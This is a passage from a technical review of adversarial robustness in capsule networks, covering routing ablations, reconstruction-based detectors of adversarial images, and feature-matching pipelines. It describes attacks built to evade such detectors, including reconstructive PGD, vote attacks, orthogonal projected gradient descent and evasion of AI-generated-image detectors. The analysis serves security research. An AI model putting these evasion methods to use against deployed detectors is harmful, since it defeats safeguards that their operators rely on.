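|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20 | 86.78 |
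| German traffic signs | 0.02 | 50.35 | 18.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49 | 1.41 |

The CIFAR-10 limit is very small, allowing a change of about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels, roughly a sixth of the usual limit of 0.031. DeepCaps classifies 91.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it loses more than half its accuracy even with this small change. ResNet20 fails sooner, but this result is weak evidence of which network would do better at the usual limit, where both might score close to zero.

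On MNIST the order is reversed. The shallow 2017 network held up better than DeepCaps, so adding capsule layers seems to have reduced robustness. The shallow network also overtook ResNet20 once the limit reached about 0.065. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, DeepCaps stayed ahead of a convolutional network of the same depth without capsules, so something in the capsule design may help there, at least against this attack. But the two networks differ in their use of vectors, squashing, routing and the margin loss, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of routing.

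DeepCaps and ResNet20 perform similarly on adversarial images transferred from one to the other. When *RobCaps* swapped 500 Carlini-Wagner images between them on CIFAR-10, DeepCaps scored 89.2% and ResNet20 86.8%, a gap that chance alone could produce with 500 images.

### Taking routing out of DeepCaps

*RobCaps* also tests routing separately, using three versions of DeepCaps. The first has the normal three rounds of dynamic routing. The second, called "without routing", has a single round, which leaves all the coupling coefficients equal. The third uses self-routing, which ignores agreement, in its final layer. Their accuracies on unaltered images differ by at most about one percentage point, so a difference under attack can't be explained by one version being a better classifier to begin with.

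The next table shows how often the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled each version, with the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation in brackets.

| Version of DeepCaps | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 86.8% (1.24) | 98.8% (1.16) | 100% (0.34) |
| Without routing | 74.0% (1.62) | 84.1% (1.27) | 100% (0.46) |
| Self-routing | 48.6% (2.28) | 54.4% (1.02) | 99.2% (0.52) |

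The fooling rates in *RobCaps* suggest that dynamic routing makes the network easier to fool, but they depend on how long the attack runs. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation can always succeed eventually, and *RobCaps* stopped the attack after ten iterations on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. A rate of 48.6% therefore means that the attack did not succeed within the iteration limit on about half the images. Those images may still have adversarial versions close by.

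The CIFAR-10 results are the easiest to interpret because the attack succeeded almost every time. Removing dynamic routing raised the average perturbation size by about a third. Even this result is uncertain, because the attack stopped after five iterations and had little time to shrink its perturbations. On traffic signs, success rate and perturbation size conflict, since the attack fooled the self-routing version least often but with the smallest perturbations.

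*RobCaps* concludes that dynamic routing contributes little to robustness, but the PGD results described in its text favour routing. The network with routing was slightly more robust on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the version without it lost accuracy faster as the perturbation limit grew. The CIFAR-10 statement may contain a slip, because it begins with "On the contrary", which would make sense only if the result favoured the version without routing. If the text is correct as written, the conclusion rests on the Carlini-Wagner attack and on a test with shifted and rotated images.

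*RobCaps* offers a plausible reason why routing might harm robustness. The network learns some wrong relations between parts and wholes in training. Routing amplifies whichever votes agree, so it can raise the network's confidence in a whole that isn't in the image as easily as in one that is.

### Routing without agreement

In a capsule network, the capsules specialise in different features, and routing by agreement coordinates them by clustering their votes. Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019), who introduced self-routing in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, suspected that the specialisation was enough. Clustering the votes takes a lot of computation, and it assumes that votes for a real object form a neat cluster, which noise can easily break up.

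In self-routing, each capsule decides where to send its vote without comparing it with any other. Capsule $i$ has a second trained matrix, $W_i^{\text{route}}$, which turns its own output $u_i$ into coupling coefficients:

$$c_{ij}=\text{softmax}\big(W_i^{\text{route}}u_i\big)_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\sum_i c_{ij}\,a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of part $i$ and $a_j$ is the activation of whole $j$. Suppose three parts with activations 1, 1 and 0.5 assign whole A coefficients of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. A's activation is then (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 2.5 = 0.56. The network also averages the parts' predictions of A's pose, but the activation would be 0.56 whether those predictions matched or completely contradicted each other. This removes agreement much more thoroughly than a single round of dynamic routing does.

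Hahn and colleagues tested dynamic, EM and self-routing on top of the same ResNet-20 convolutional layers, using FGSM attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each network, they counted only the images it had classified correctly before the attack. Both convolutional baselines were much easier to fool than the capsule networks, and self-routing was the hardest to fool. Adding capsules to each layer made self-routing more robust but often made the other two methods less robust. They concluded that capsule networks may not need routing by agreement to be robust.

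The number of learned parameters doesn't explain these results. With one routing layer, the dynamic-routing network had 5.8 million parameters, while the EM and self-routing networks had about 0.9 million each. One of the convolutional baselines also had 0.9 million but was much easier to fool.

In the reviews released by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer of the paper wrote that gating alone (setting how much each part counts) might be what matters, or else that the usual test tasks make no use of agreement. Self-routing assigns each part without using information from the other parts, so a part that could belong to several wholes has to be assigned to one in advance or have its vote split. This ambiguity rarely arises in a picture of one centred object. The second possibility therefore leaves open whether agreement would help with crowded scenes.

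Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition*, replaced routing with attention over graphs. They treat the capsules of each type, spread over the image, as points in a graph with stronger links between nearby points. For each class, the network computes an attention weight for every capsule, taking its neighbours into account, and adds up the weighted capsules. It then averages the sums from all the capsule types. The length of this average decides the class, so some reward for agreement remains.

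Gu and Tresp compared the graph capsule network with dynamic, EM and self-routing on a ResNet-20 base, using FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack at limits from 0.01 to 0.05. All the capsule networks resisted the attacks better than the convolutional ones, which the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled every time at 0.05. The graph version resisted best, with only 0.28 million parameters. Gu and Tresp concluded that the advantages of capsule networks can't be due to routing, and suggested that attention filters out some of the noisy features.

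### A stricter measure of agreement

Perhaps routing fails to help because it measures agreement badly. Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2018) argue in *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* that both established methods have this flaw. Dynamic routing measures agreement with a scalar product, which can be large simply because a vote is long, even if the whole it supports is barely active. In EM routing, training can set the constant $\beta_a$ so high that a whole becomes active even when its votes disagree.

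Their alternative, scaled-distance agreement, changes two steps of dynamic routing. It first shortens any vote that is longer than the output of the part that cast it. That output is always shorter than 1, so a false vote of length 1.5, which tipped the earlier worked example, could not occur. It then scores each vote by its distance from the whole's current output $v_j$:

$$b_{ij}=t_i\,\|\hat u_{j|i}-v_j\|,\qquad t_i=-\frac{\ln\big(0.9(J-1)\big)-\ln 0.1}{0.5\,\max_j\|\hat u_{j|i}-v_j\|},$$

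where $J$ is the number of wholes. The factor $t_i$ is negative, so a short distance gives a high score. Its size makes the choice decisive. If one whole is half as far from the vote as all the others, it gets a coupling coefficient of 0.9. Without the scaling, no coefficient could exceed 0.45 when there are ten wholes.

Peer and colleagues also measured how decisively a trained network routes its votes, on a scale from 0 (every whole gets an equal share) to 1 (each part's vote goes to a single whole). On MNIST, scaled-distance agreement scored 0.48, EM routing 0.31 and dynamic routing 0.02. With ten wholes, a part scores 0.02 when one whole gets a weight of 0.2 and the others get 0.09 each. Weights this close to equal would help explain why removing dynamic routing often changes little.

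The new method appears to perform very well under PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the limit on the change to each pixel in the headings.

| Routing | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.5 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | smallNORB, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 55.76 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| EM | 10.49 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Scaled distance | 97.10 | 92.40 | 20.11 | 59.01 | 34.89 |

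But Peer and colleagues trained the scaled-distance network on adversarial images, made with 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.3. They don't say whether they did the same for the other two networks, and those networks' near-zero accuracies at the same limit suggest they did not. Adversarial training alone could account for most of the difference. Crediting the new measure of agreement would require a comparison with a dynamic-routing network trained the same way.

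Peer and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing their network with a convolutional one that also had adversarial training. On MNIST, their network still scored 20% at a perturbation limit of 0.5, while the convolutional network's accuracy fell to zero beyond 0.3. However, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey. The network must then give every image the same label, which can be correct for only about 11% of the test set, the share of the most common digit. PGD therefore missed successful perturbations for at least 9% of the images, so the 20% score is a sign of gradient masking.

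### Why affine robustness is a different matter

Much of the evidence against routing concerns affine transformations, which shift, rotate, stretch or shear a whole image. In a 2021 comparison of capsule and convolutional networks, Gu and colleagues trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on AffNIST, a set of transformed digits. They stopped training each network when it reached about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits, so that all the networks had the same baseline.

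| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on AffNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, fully connected layers | 35.4 | 66 |
| Capsule, dynamic routing | 13.5 | 79 |
| Capsule, without routing | 13.5 | 81.81 |
| Capsule, shared matrices, dynamic routing | 7.5 | 89.03 |
| Capsule, shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 | 93.21 |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 5.3 | 94.11 |

The original claim for capsule networks was based on the first two rows of the table. Gu and colleagues argue that the convolutional network in that comparison was a weak baseline. A plain convolutional network that averages each feature over the whole image before classifying beats every capsule network in the table, with the fewest parameters. Removing routing helps in both comparisons. Among the capsule networks, the largest gain comes from using the same vote matrices for all the parts, which Gu and colleagues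 say works much like average pooling.

Routing did help on images of two overlapping digits, where Gu and colleagues' capsule network scored 93.3% with routing and 90.1% without. They attribute the gain to greater modelling capacity, and a convolutional network with large filters scored higher than both.

These results do not show how the networks would perform under attack, and Gu and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion about that. An affine transformation of a flat image has six parameters, and the testers chose their values without looking at the network. An adversarial perturbation can have as many independent parameters as the image has pixels, and the attacker chooses the worst combination for one particular network. Average pooling helps with a shifted digit because it ignores where a feature appears, but this does not protect against false features.

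A network that is more robust to image transformations can be less robust to adversarial attacks. In *RobCaps*, ResNet20 classified 89.8% of transformed traffic signs correctly, more than DeepCaps (for which the paper gives both 81.1% and 84.1%), but DeepCaps did far better on traffic signs under PGD. On MNIST, DeepCaps did better than the 2017 network on transformed digits but worse on attacked ones.

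### Whether the attacks were strong enough to tell

Four of these studies attacked networks with different kinds of routing, and they used very different tests.

| Study | Compared with dynamic routing | Attacks | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RobCaps* | One round; self-routing | PGD; Carlini-Wagner, at most 5 or 10 iterations on two datasets | Same for one round and three |
| Hahn and colleagues | EM; self-routing | FGSM at 0.1; BIM | 5.8 million for dynamic, 0.9 million for the others |
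| Gu and Tresp | EM; self-routing; graph pooling | FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.28 million for graph pooling, 5.8 million for dynamic |
| Peer and colleagues | EM; scaled distance | FGSM and PGD, 0.1 to 0.5 | Same layers for dynamic and scaled distance |

FGSM is a poor way to rank routing methods. In the MNIST tests by Peer and colleagues at a perturbation limit of 0.1, FGSM left dynamic routing with 79% accuracy and EM routing with 75%, but PGD left them with 56% and 10%. The FGSM results for self-routing could hide differences just as large. Hahn and colleagues also ran BIM, but like FGSM, it follows the network's own gradient.

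None of the four studies adapted its attack to the routing. This probably made dynamic routing look more robust than it is, since the vote attack of Gu, Wu and Tresp did more damage by leaving routing out of the gradient. Even with this likely advantage, dynamic routing did worse than a single round in the Carlini-Wagner results of *RobCaps*, which weakens the case that routing protects the network. This doesn't establish that self-routing is better. Its softmax has a very small gradient when a capsule is confident, so standard attacks may miss some of its weaknesses too.

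Gu, Wu and Tresp came closest to an ablation under an adaptive attack when they compared the 2017 capsule network with a convolutional network of the same layout but no routing. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD fooled the network without routing 97.9% of the time and the capsule network 90.6%, but attacking the capsule network's votes raised its rate to 94.7%. More than half of its apparent advantage came from the choice of attack. The capsule network also used squashing, which the other network lacked, so the remaining three points can't be credited to routing alone.

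## Whether a false whole can be caught by reconstructing the image

Even when an attacker has made the votes agree on a false whole, the image usually still shows the true one. The 2017 capsule network includes a small extra network that could reveal this mismatch by redrawing the input from the output of a single class capsule. If the capsule network mistakes an altered 4 for a 9, the redrawn image should look like a 9 and differ noticeably from the input, even if the votes agreed perfectly.

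### How the check works

The decoder, which redraws the image, receives the outputs of all ten class capsules (160 numbers) with every capsule except one set to zero. Two hidden layers turn those numbers into an image. During training, only the correct class's capsule keeps its values, and the decoder learns to match the input as closely as possible. At test time, only the winning capsule keeps its values, so the reconstruction is class-conditional: it depends on which class won.

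Write $f(x)$ for the predicted class, $v_{f(x)}$ for the output of the winning capsule and $r$ for the decoder. The system flags an input as adversarial if

$$\|r(v_{f(x)})-x\|_2>\theta .$$

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (*DARCCC*, 2018) proposed this test and set the threshold $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on clean validation images. About 5% of clean images therefore cause a false alarm. Setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks, so the test isn't specific to any one attack.

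How much protection can the test give? Let $D_t$ be the distance from the original image to the nearest image that the decoder can draw from the capsule of a false class $t$. After a perturbation $\delta$, the reconstruction error is at least $D_t-\|\delta\|_2$, so an attack towards $t$ can escape only if

$$\|\delta\|_2\ge D_t-\theta .$$

If $D_t$ is 6 and $\theta$ is 4, for example, every undetected attack needs a perturbation of at least 2, no matter how the attacker finds it. But $D_t$ could be small, which would weaken this bound. In training, the decoder draws from capsule $t$ only when the image belongs to class $t$, so training doesn't determine what it draws from unusual values of the capsule's 16 numbers. The attacker can influence those values, and the decoder might draw something close to the original object from them.

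### Results against standard attacks

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton tested detection by reconstruction on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, comparing a capsule network with two convolutional networks. One of the convolutional networks is class-conditional, like the capsule network. It divides its last hidden layer into ten groups, sums each group to get a class score, and passes only the winning group to the decoder. The other passes the whole layer. All three networks have the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, only the capsule network could detect BIM attacks.

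A year later, the same three researchers, with Yao Qin and two others, published fuller results in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019). They measured the undetected rate, the share of all attempted attacks that both change the prediction and pass the test. The table gives this rate in per cent. The last two columns show an attack designed for the detector, which the next part of this section explains.

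| Dataset | Network | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Reconstructive PGD | Reconstructive PGD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Capsule | 0 | 19 | 37.9 | 33.7 |
| | Convolutional, class-conditional | 0 | 28 | 87.7 | 68.1 |
| | Convolutional, whole layer | 0 | 63 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule | 51 | 68 | 75.5 | 29.8 |
| | Convolutional, class-conditional | 24 | 72 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| | Convolutional, whole layer | 34 | 87 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
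| SVHN | Capsule | 68 | 94 | 97.5 | 79.2 |
| | Convolutional, class-conditional | 89 | 90 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| | Convolutional, whole layer | 92 | 95 | 99.9 | 99.3 |

(For the class-conditional convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the paper's main text gives 84.4% under the targeted attack and its appendix gives 72.0%. The main text seems to have copied a figure for a different attack, so the table uses the appendix.)

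The reconstruction test may detect PGD perfectly on MNIST simply because it detects noise, which would make the result weaker support for the reasoning about false wholes than it appears. The decoder learns from clean images and can't redraw a perturbation, so even if it redrew the original digit perfectly, the error would equal the size of the perturbation. Qin and colleagues let the attacker change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3, which allows an $L_2$ size of up to 8.4. Detecting noise would also explain why the test works equally well on the convolutional network that passes its whole layer to the decoder, with no capsules and no class information, and why Frosst, Sabour and Hinton found that their test flagged altered images whether or not the prediction had changed.

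The Carlini-Wagner attack is a better test of class-conditional reconstruction because it minimizes the perturbation and so adds little noise. On MNIST, conditioning on the class cut the convolutional network's undetected rate from 63% to 28%, and the capsule network's rate was 19%. So the predicted class helps expose a false answer, and most of the gain does not require capsules. On SVHN, the attack passed the reconstruction test at least 90% of the time with all three networks.

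### An attack that also controls the reconstruction

An attacker who knows about the test can make the reconstruction error part of the attack. The reconstructive attack repeats two steps, one against the classifier and one against the detector:

$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+c\,\beta\;\text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,y)\Big),$$

$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\delta-c\,(1-\beta)\;\text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\big\|r(v_{f(x+\delta)})-(x+\delta)\big\|_2\Big).$$

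Here $c$ is the step size, $\text{clip}_\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel within the limit, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two aims. In the targeted version, the attacker lowers the loss for the target class in the first step. Qin and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each network and dataset to get the highest undetected rate. They also tried combining the two aims in a single weighted loss, but this gave a weaker attack.

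The reconstructive version of PGD greatly increased the undetected rate on MNIST, but it fooled the capsule network only 50.7% of the time, compared with 86% for targeted PGD. It fooled the convolutional networks more than 95% of the time. On SVHN, the capsule network's advantage nearly vanished if the attack could produce any wrong class.

On Fashion-MNIST, the untargeted attack escaped detection 75.5% of the time and the targeted one only 29.8%. An untargeted attacker can settle for a similar-looking class, such as turning a shirt into a T-shirt, while a targeted attacker may have to turn a bag into a sweater. Qin and colleagues measured the success rate for every pair of classes and found that it depended heavily on how similar the two classes look for the capsule network, but not for the convolutional networks. They took this as a sign that the capsule network relies on features that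 people also use.

### The claim that undetected attacks stop being adversarial

Some of the images that passed the test had visibly changed. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton had already noticed this in 2018, when they attacked SVHN digits with a reconstructive version of BIM and several of the results looked like the target digit, 0. But they had set the perturbation limit to 0.01 times the number of steps, and they ran 100 steps. If the same rule applied to this attack, the limit was 1, which allowed the attack to change any pixel from black to white and so draw a new digit. The type of network also mattered, because on Fashion-MNIST only the attacks on the capsule network produced pictures resembling the target.

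*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) bases a defence on the observation. If an attacker can escape detection only by making a 3 look like an 8, the network is right to answer 8, and the attack has been "deflected". The defence aims to make the network and people agree, rather than to keep the original answer.

Their network adds 15 background capsules to the ten class capsules, so that the class capsule doesn't have to encode the scenery. It flags an image if any of three tests fails:

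- The reconstruction from the winning capsule must be close enough to the input, as before.
- The winning capsule must give a closer reconstruction than any losing capsule does.
- The network must assign the reconstruction to the same class as the input. Extra training encourages this on clean images.

Qin and colleagues then built an attack on these tests. After each PGD step against the classifier, a further step lowers

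$$\alpha_1\,\|r(v_{f(x')})-x'\|_2-\alpha_2\,\overline{\|r(v_k)-x'\|_2}+\alpha_3\,L\big(r(v_{f(x')}),f(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and the bar denotes an average over the losing classes $k$. The three terms correspond to the three tests. The attack worked best with $\alpha_2=0$, so the final version made no direct attempt to pass the comparison with the losing capsules.

On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, 28.9% of these attacks succeeded without being detected. For attacks designed for two other recent detectors, the rates were 97.8% and 98.4%. On SVHN, with a limit of 16 levels, plain PGD fooled the classifier 96.0% of the time, and the new attack did so 69.0% of the time. Qin and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the new attack's need to avoid detection as well.

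To find out what the undetected images looked like, Qin and colleagues asked online workers to label SVHN images as digits, without telling them about the attacks. Five workers labelled each of 1,500 images, which included clean images, successful attacks that had escaped the three tests, and successful PGD attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. Among the undetected transfer attacks, which were computed on a second network of the same design, 69.7% received the target label, compared with 14.3% of transfer attacks on the convolutional network.

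This large difference supports the claim for house numbers, but it overstates the effect of the design because the two groups of images were selected differently. The capsule images had to pass three tests that remove many poor imitations of the target, while the convolutional network's images faced no detector. A fairer comparison would have put a detector on that network too. People also labelled a smaller share of images as the target for white-box attacks than for transfer attacks, so the attacker with the most knowledge did best at keeping the original appearance. Even among transfer attacks, about three in ten images did not get the target label.

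The defence also doesn't depend on routing by agreement, because the network's specification lists only one round of dynamic routing, which leaves all the coupling coefficients equal. The protection must come from the reconstruction tests, the training that supports them, or other features of the network.

### Attacking the votes and the detector together

Gradient masking may weaken the reconstructive attack, as it does ordinary attacks on capsule networks. Gu, Wu and Tresp therefore combined the reconstructive attack with their vote attack, which replaces the routed outputs with a plain average of the votes. They kept the step that lowers the reconstruction error and tested the combined attack on the original 2017 network with Qin and colleagues' 5% threshold.

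The table gives undetected rates on Fashion-MNIST in per cent, for untargeted attacks that take the detector into account.

| Network and target of the attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, whole layer | 77.3 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| Convolutional, class-conditional | 75.9 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| Capsule, outputs | 37.2 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Capsule, votes | 66.5 | 85.2 | 86.1 |

When PGD targeted the capsule network's outputs, that network had the lowest undetected rate of the three. When PGD targeted the votes instead, its rate rose 7.9 points to 86.1%, above that of the class-conditional convolutional network. Under FGSM the capsule network still had the lowest rate, but its lead shrank from about 39 points to 9.

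Most of the increase in the undetected rate under PGD came from fooling the classifier more often, and the rest came from fooling the detector more often. The attack on the outputs changed the prediction 89.7% of the time, and the attack on the votes changed it 95.6% of the time. Dividing the undetected rates by these figures shows that the detector missed 87% of the successful output attacks and 90% of the successful vote attacks. It also flagged about one in 20 clean images, so it was already nearly useless on this dataset against the output attack.

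The vote attack also increased the undetected rate from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. The two research groups' figures aren't directly comparable. Gu, Wu and Tresp found that plain PGD on MNIST escaped detection 33.1% of the time with the capsule network, whereas Qin and colleagues had reported 0%. A smaller perturbation limit could cause such a gap because it would add less noise to the reconstruction error, but differences in training or in the attack could also cause it.

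### Whether the undetected images look like the target

A high undetected rate doesn't by itself refute the deflection claim, because the claim is that undetected images are no longer adversarial. Gu, Wu and Tresp looked at SVHN images attacked towards the digit 0, with a limit of 12 brightness levels. Some looked like a 0 to the human eye, but others didn't. Large digits and digits with thin strokes were hard to change. The images from the vote attack looked much like those from the output attack, so the vote attack's higher undetected rate probably didn't come from making images look more like the target. But Gu, Wu and Tresp didn't ask people to label the images, so we don't know what share of the undetected attacks were still adversarial.

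They also did not attack the 2020 network with its three tests. The vote attack would probably make little difference there, because with 16 votes for each class and equal coupling coefficients of 1/25, the routed sum is 0.64 times the average vote, and there are no further rounds for the attack to bypass. Testing the deflection results would require a stronger attack of a different kind.

One candidate comes from Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They explain that an attack on a classifier and a detector can waste much of its perturbation on one of them. It may push the detector's score far below the threshold, for instance, while the classifier still gives the right answer. Their basic remedy is to work on the detector only when the classifier is already wrong, and on the classifier otherwise.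 The two gradients often point in opposite directions, though, so that each step undoes the last. To prevent this, the attack removes from each step the part that would affect the other aim. If $g$ is the detector's score, a step on the classifier's loss uses

$$\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|_2^2}\,\nabla g ,$$

which leaves $g$ unchanged for small steps. Bryniarski and colleagues broke four published detectors this way. For one of them, its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the new attack succeeded every time under the same perturbation limit.

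None of the four detectors used reconstruction, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it does offer another explanation for the drop in attack success from 96.0% to 69.0% on SVHN. The attack by Qin and colleagues takes steps against both the classifier and the detector in every round, even when one of them has already failed. Some of the drop may therefore come from wasted perturbation rather than the difficulty of escaping detection.

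An attacker could also try to defeat the deflection claim by adding a penalty for resembling the target, or by producing many candidates and keeping those that still look like the original. The human study suggests that many such candidates may exist.

### From small images to photographs

The evidence for deflection is weaker on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues showed one selected image per class, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 25 brightness levels, about three times the limit in their detection tests. They acknowledge that attacks on CIFAR-10 don't reliably produce images that resemble the target class, although the images are much harder to identify than clean ones. So the 28.9% of attacks that escaped detection at the smaller limit probably include many that are adversarial in the ordinary sense.

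The difference between the datasets isn't surprising. Turning a 3 into an 8 takes a few extra strokes in a 32 by 32 pixel image, and many house numbers have low contrast. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a lorry takes changes far larger than 8 or 16 brightness levels per pixel. An attacker held to that limit can't draw the target, so deflection on photographs would require undetected attacks to be nearly impossible.

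Reconstruction also becomes harder with large photographs, and Qin and colleagues pointed out two problems in their 2019 paper. First, two images with similar content can be far apart in $L_2$ distance, so the reconstruction error is a weaker sign of whether the network has named the right object. Second, it makes little sense to redraw a whole scene from the capsule of one object in it. The background capsules of 2020 address the second problem, but only for images as small as CIFAR-10's.

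Other researchers have used more powerful generative models to redraw the image. *Defense-GAN* (2018), an early example, measured the distance between an image and the closest match that a generator trained on clean images could produce, without using the predicted class. It could detect FGSM attacks on MNIST, but *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019) reports that adaptive attacks had broken two defences that clean the image with generative models not conditioned on the class.

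*MixDefense* (2021) conditions its generator on the predicted label, as the capsule decoder does. In its adaptive tests, the reconstructed images still matched the false label as the perturbation grew, so they still did not match the input. It concludes that a successful adaptive attack is "rather difficult, if not impossible", which is a bold conclusion to draw from a case study by the defence's own designers.

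*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems that caption photographs. A text-to-image model draws a new picture from the system's caption, and separate networks called image encoders turn both pictures into lists of numbers. The defence flags the input if the cosine similarity between the two lists is too low. This avoids the $L_2$ problem, since a new picture of the same kind of scene can score well without matching the original pixel by pixel. With ten encoders, the average similarity for one captioning system fell from 0.668 on clean images to 0.399 under attack. For an ordinary image classifier under PGD, it fell only from 0.652 to 0.523.

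But image encoders are neural networks too, and an attacker can try to fool them along with the captioning system. Fares and colleagues therefore pick the generator and the encoders at random and add small random changes to the encoders' weights. They report that the defence still helps against attackers who know all the models it may choose from. The randomness makes attacks require more computation, but an attacker can average gradients over many random choices, so independent tests would be valuable.

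Attacks on a related task show how easily an attacker can control reconstruction error on photographs. Some detectors of AI-generated pictures run an image through a generative model and compare the output with the input, on the principle that such models reproduce generated pictures better than real ones. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked three of these detectors with 100 steps of PGD and a limit of 8 brightness levels. Each test set contained 5,000 photographs from ImageNet and 5,000 generated pictures, and accuracy fell to nearly zero for all four generators tested. If the accuracy covers both halves of each set, the attacks must have made real photographs look generated and generated pictures look real.

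*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) shows that imperceptible changes can increase the reconstruction error of generated pictures enough that detectors classify them as real. Other reconstruction-based detectors also misclassified the altered pictures. A class-conditional detector is harder to attack, because the attacker must change the predicted class while keeping the reconstruction error low. Still, these attacks undermine the assumption that small changes to a photograph leave its reconstruction error roughly unchanged.

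## Whether geometric consensus can be forged in matching and mapping systems

Systems that match photographs check whether the matched details agree geometrically, a safeguard much older than neural-network reconstruction. Two pictures of the same building share hundreds of details, and a single change of camera position should explain how all of them moved. RANSAC searches for that change, and the system rejects the pair if too few details fit it. Attackers can clearly make such systems fail, but it is disputed whether they can also plant false details that fit together well enough to be accepted.

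Matching and mapping systems output a transformation or a camera pose, not the name of an object. An attack can therefore prevent localization without forging a consensus, but it must forge one to make the system accept a false position that the attacker chose.

### The matching pipeline

Search engines that look for copies of a picture, robots that map their surroundings and programs that build 3D models from photographs use mostly the same pipeline. *Cross-View Feature Matching* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its components, from hand-designed ones to neural networks.

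1. A detector picks out keypoints, which are small distinctive spots, such as corners, that it should find again from another viewpoint.
2. For each keypoint, the system computes a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the surrounding pixels.
3. A matcher pairs keypoints from the two images. The classic rule pairs two keypoints if each has the other's most similar descriptor.
4. RANSAC fits a geometric model to the matches.
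5. The system accepts the pair of images if the consensus set is large enough.

The model is usually a homography or an essential matrix. A homography $H$ relates two views of a flat surface. It sends each point $x$ to one definite point $x'\sim Hx$, and four matches determine it. An essential matrix $E$ relates two views of any rigid scene from calibrated cameras. It takes five matches and imposes only

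$$x'^{\top}E\,x=0,$$

which says that $x'$ lies somewhere on a certain line. The position along the line depends on how far away the point is.

The essential matrix is much easier to satisfy than a homography. In a 640 by 480 pixel image with a tolerance of 2 pixels, a random false match fits a given homography about once in 24,000 cases, because it has to land in a circle of radius 2 pixels. It fits a given essential matrix about once in 120, because it only has to land in a strip 4 pixels wide. An attacker can likewise move a false match along its epipolar line, and the system will infer a different depth.

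Systems with learned components still use this last check. *LightGlue* (2023), a neural network that matches keypoints, passes its matches to RANSAC, or to a refined version called LO-RANSAC, to estimate the relative pose of two cameras.

An attacker can delete true keypoints, add false ones, or plant a copied texture. Planting a copied texture is the most dangerous, because all the matches between two copies fit one transformation and can outnumber the surviving true matches.

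A texture fixed in the scene doesn't forge geometric consensus by itself. A poster on a wall is a real object, and its matches between two video frames support the true motion of the camera. To make the matches support a false motion, the attacker also needs a second copy of the texture elsewhere that the system confuses with the first, a pattern that looks the same from several directions, an image that moves, or direct access to the image files.

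### Deleting keypoints from a picture

The earliest of these attacks tried to hide pirated pictures from search engines. Their target was SIFT, a widely used hand-designed detector and descriptor. SIFT blurs the image by two slightly different amounts, subtracts one result from the other, and places keypoints where the difference $D$ has a local peak or trough. In 2009, Hsu, Lu and Pei proposed deleting a keypoint by adding a small patch that makes

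$$d=D(x_1,y_1,\sigma)-D(x_2,y_2,\sigma)$$

equal to zero, where the two terms are the highest and second-highest values in the neighbourhood. The peak is then no longer unique, and SIFT finds no keypoint there.

Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, took 1,000 of the 100,000 photographs in a search system, altered them at seven strengths, and used the altered copies as queries. The system found the original every time.

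At its highest strength, the attack removed 871 of the 1,034 keypoints in an average picture, but the deletions created 605 new ones, usually close to the old positions. A descriptor summarises the area around a keypoint, so a keypoint that has moved slightly still has nearly the same descriptor and still matches.

Do and colleagues ranked images by matching scores and described no geometric check, so their result doesn't show whether the attack would defeat RANSAC. The displaced keypoints might have fallen outside RANSAC's tolerance, but 163 of the original keypoints survived on average. If all 768 keypoints in the altered picture found a match and only those 163 fitted the true model, RANSAC would need about 2,300 samples of four matches for a 99% chance of drawing at least one with only correct matches. That is a modest amount of computation, so crudely deleting keypoints is a poor way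 to defeat geometric verification.

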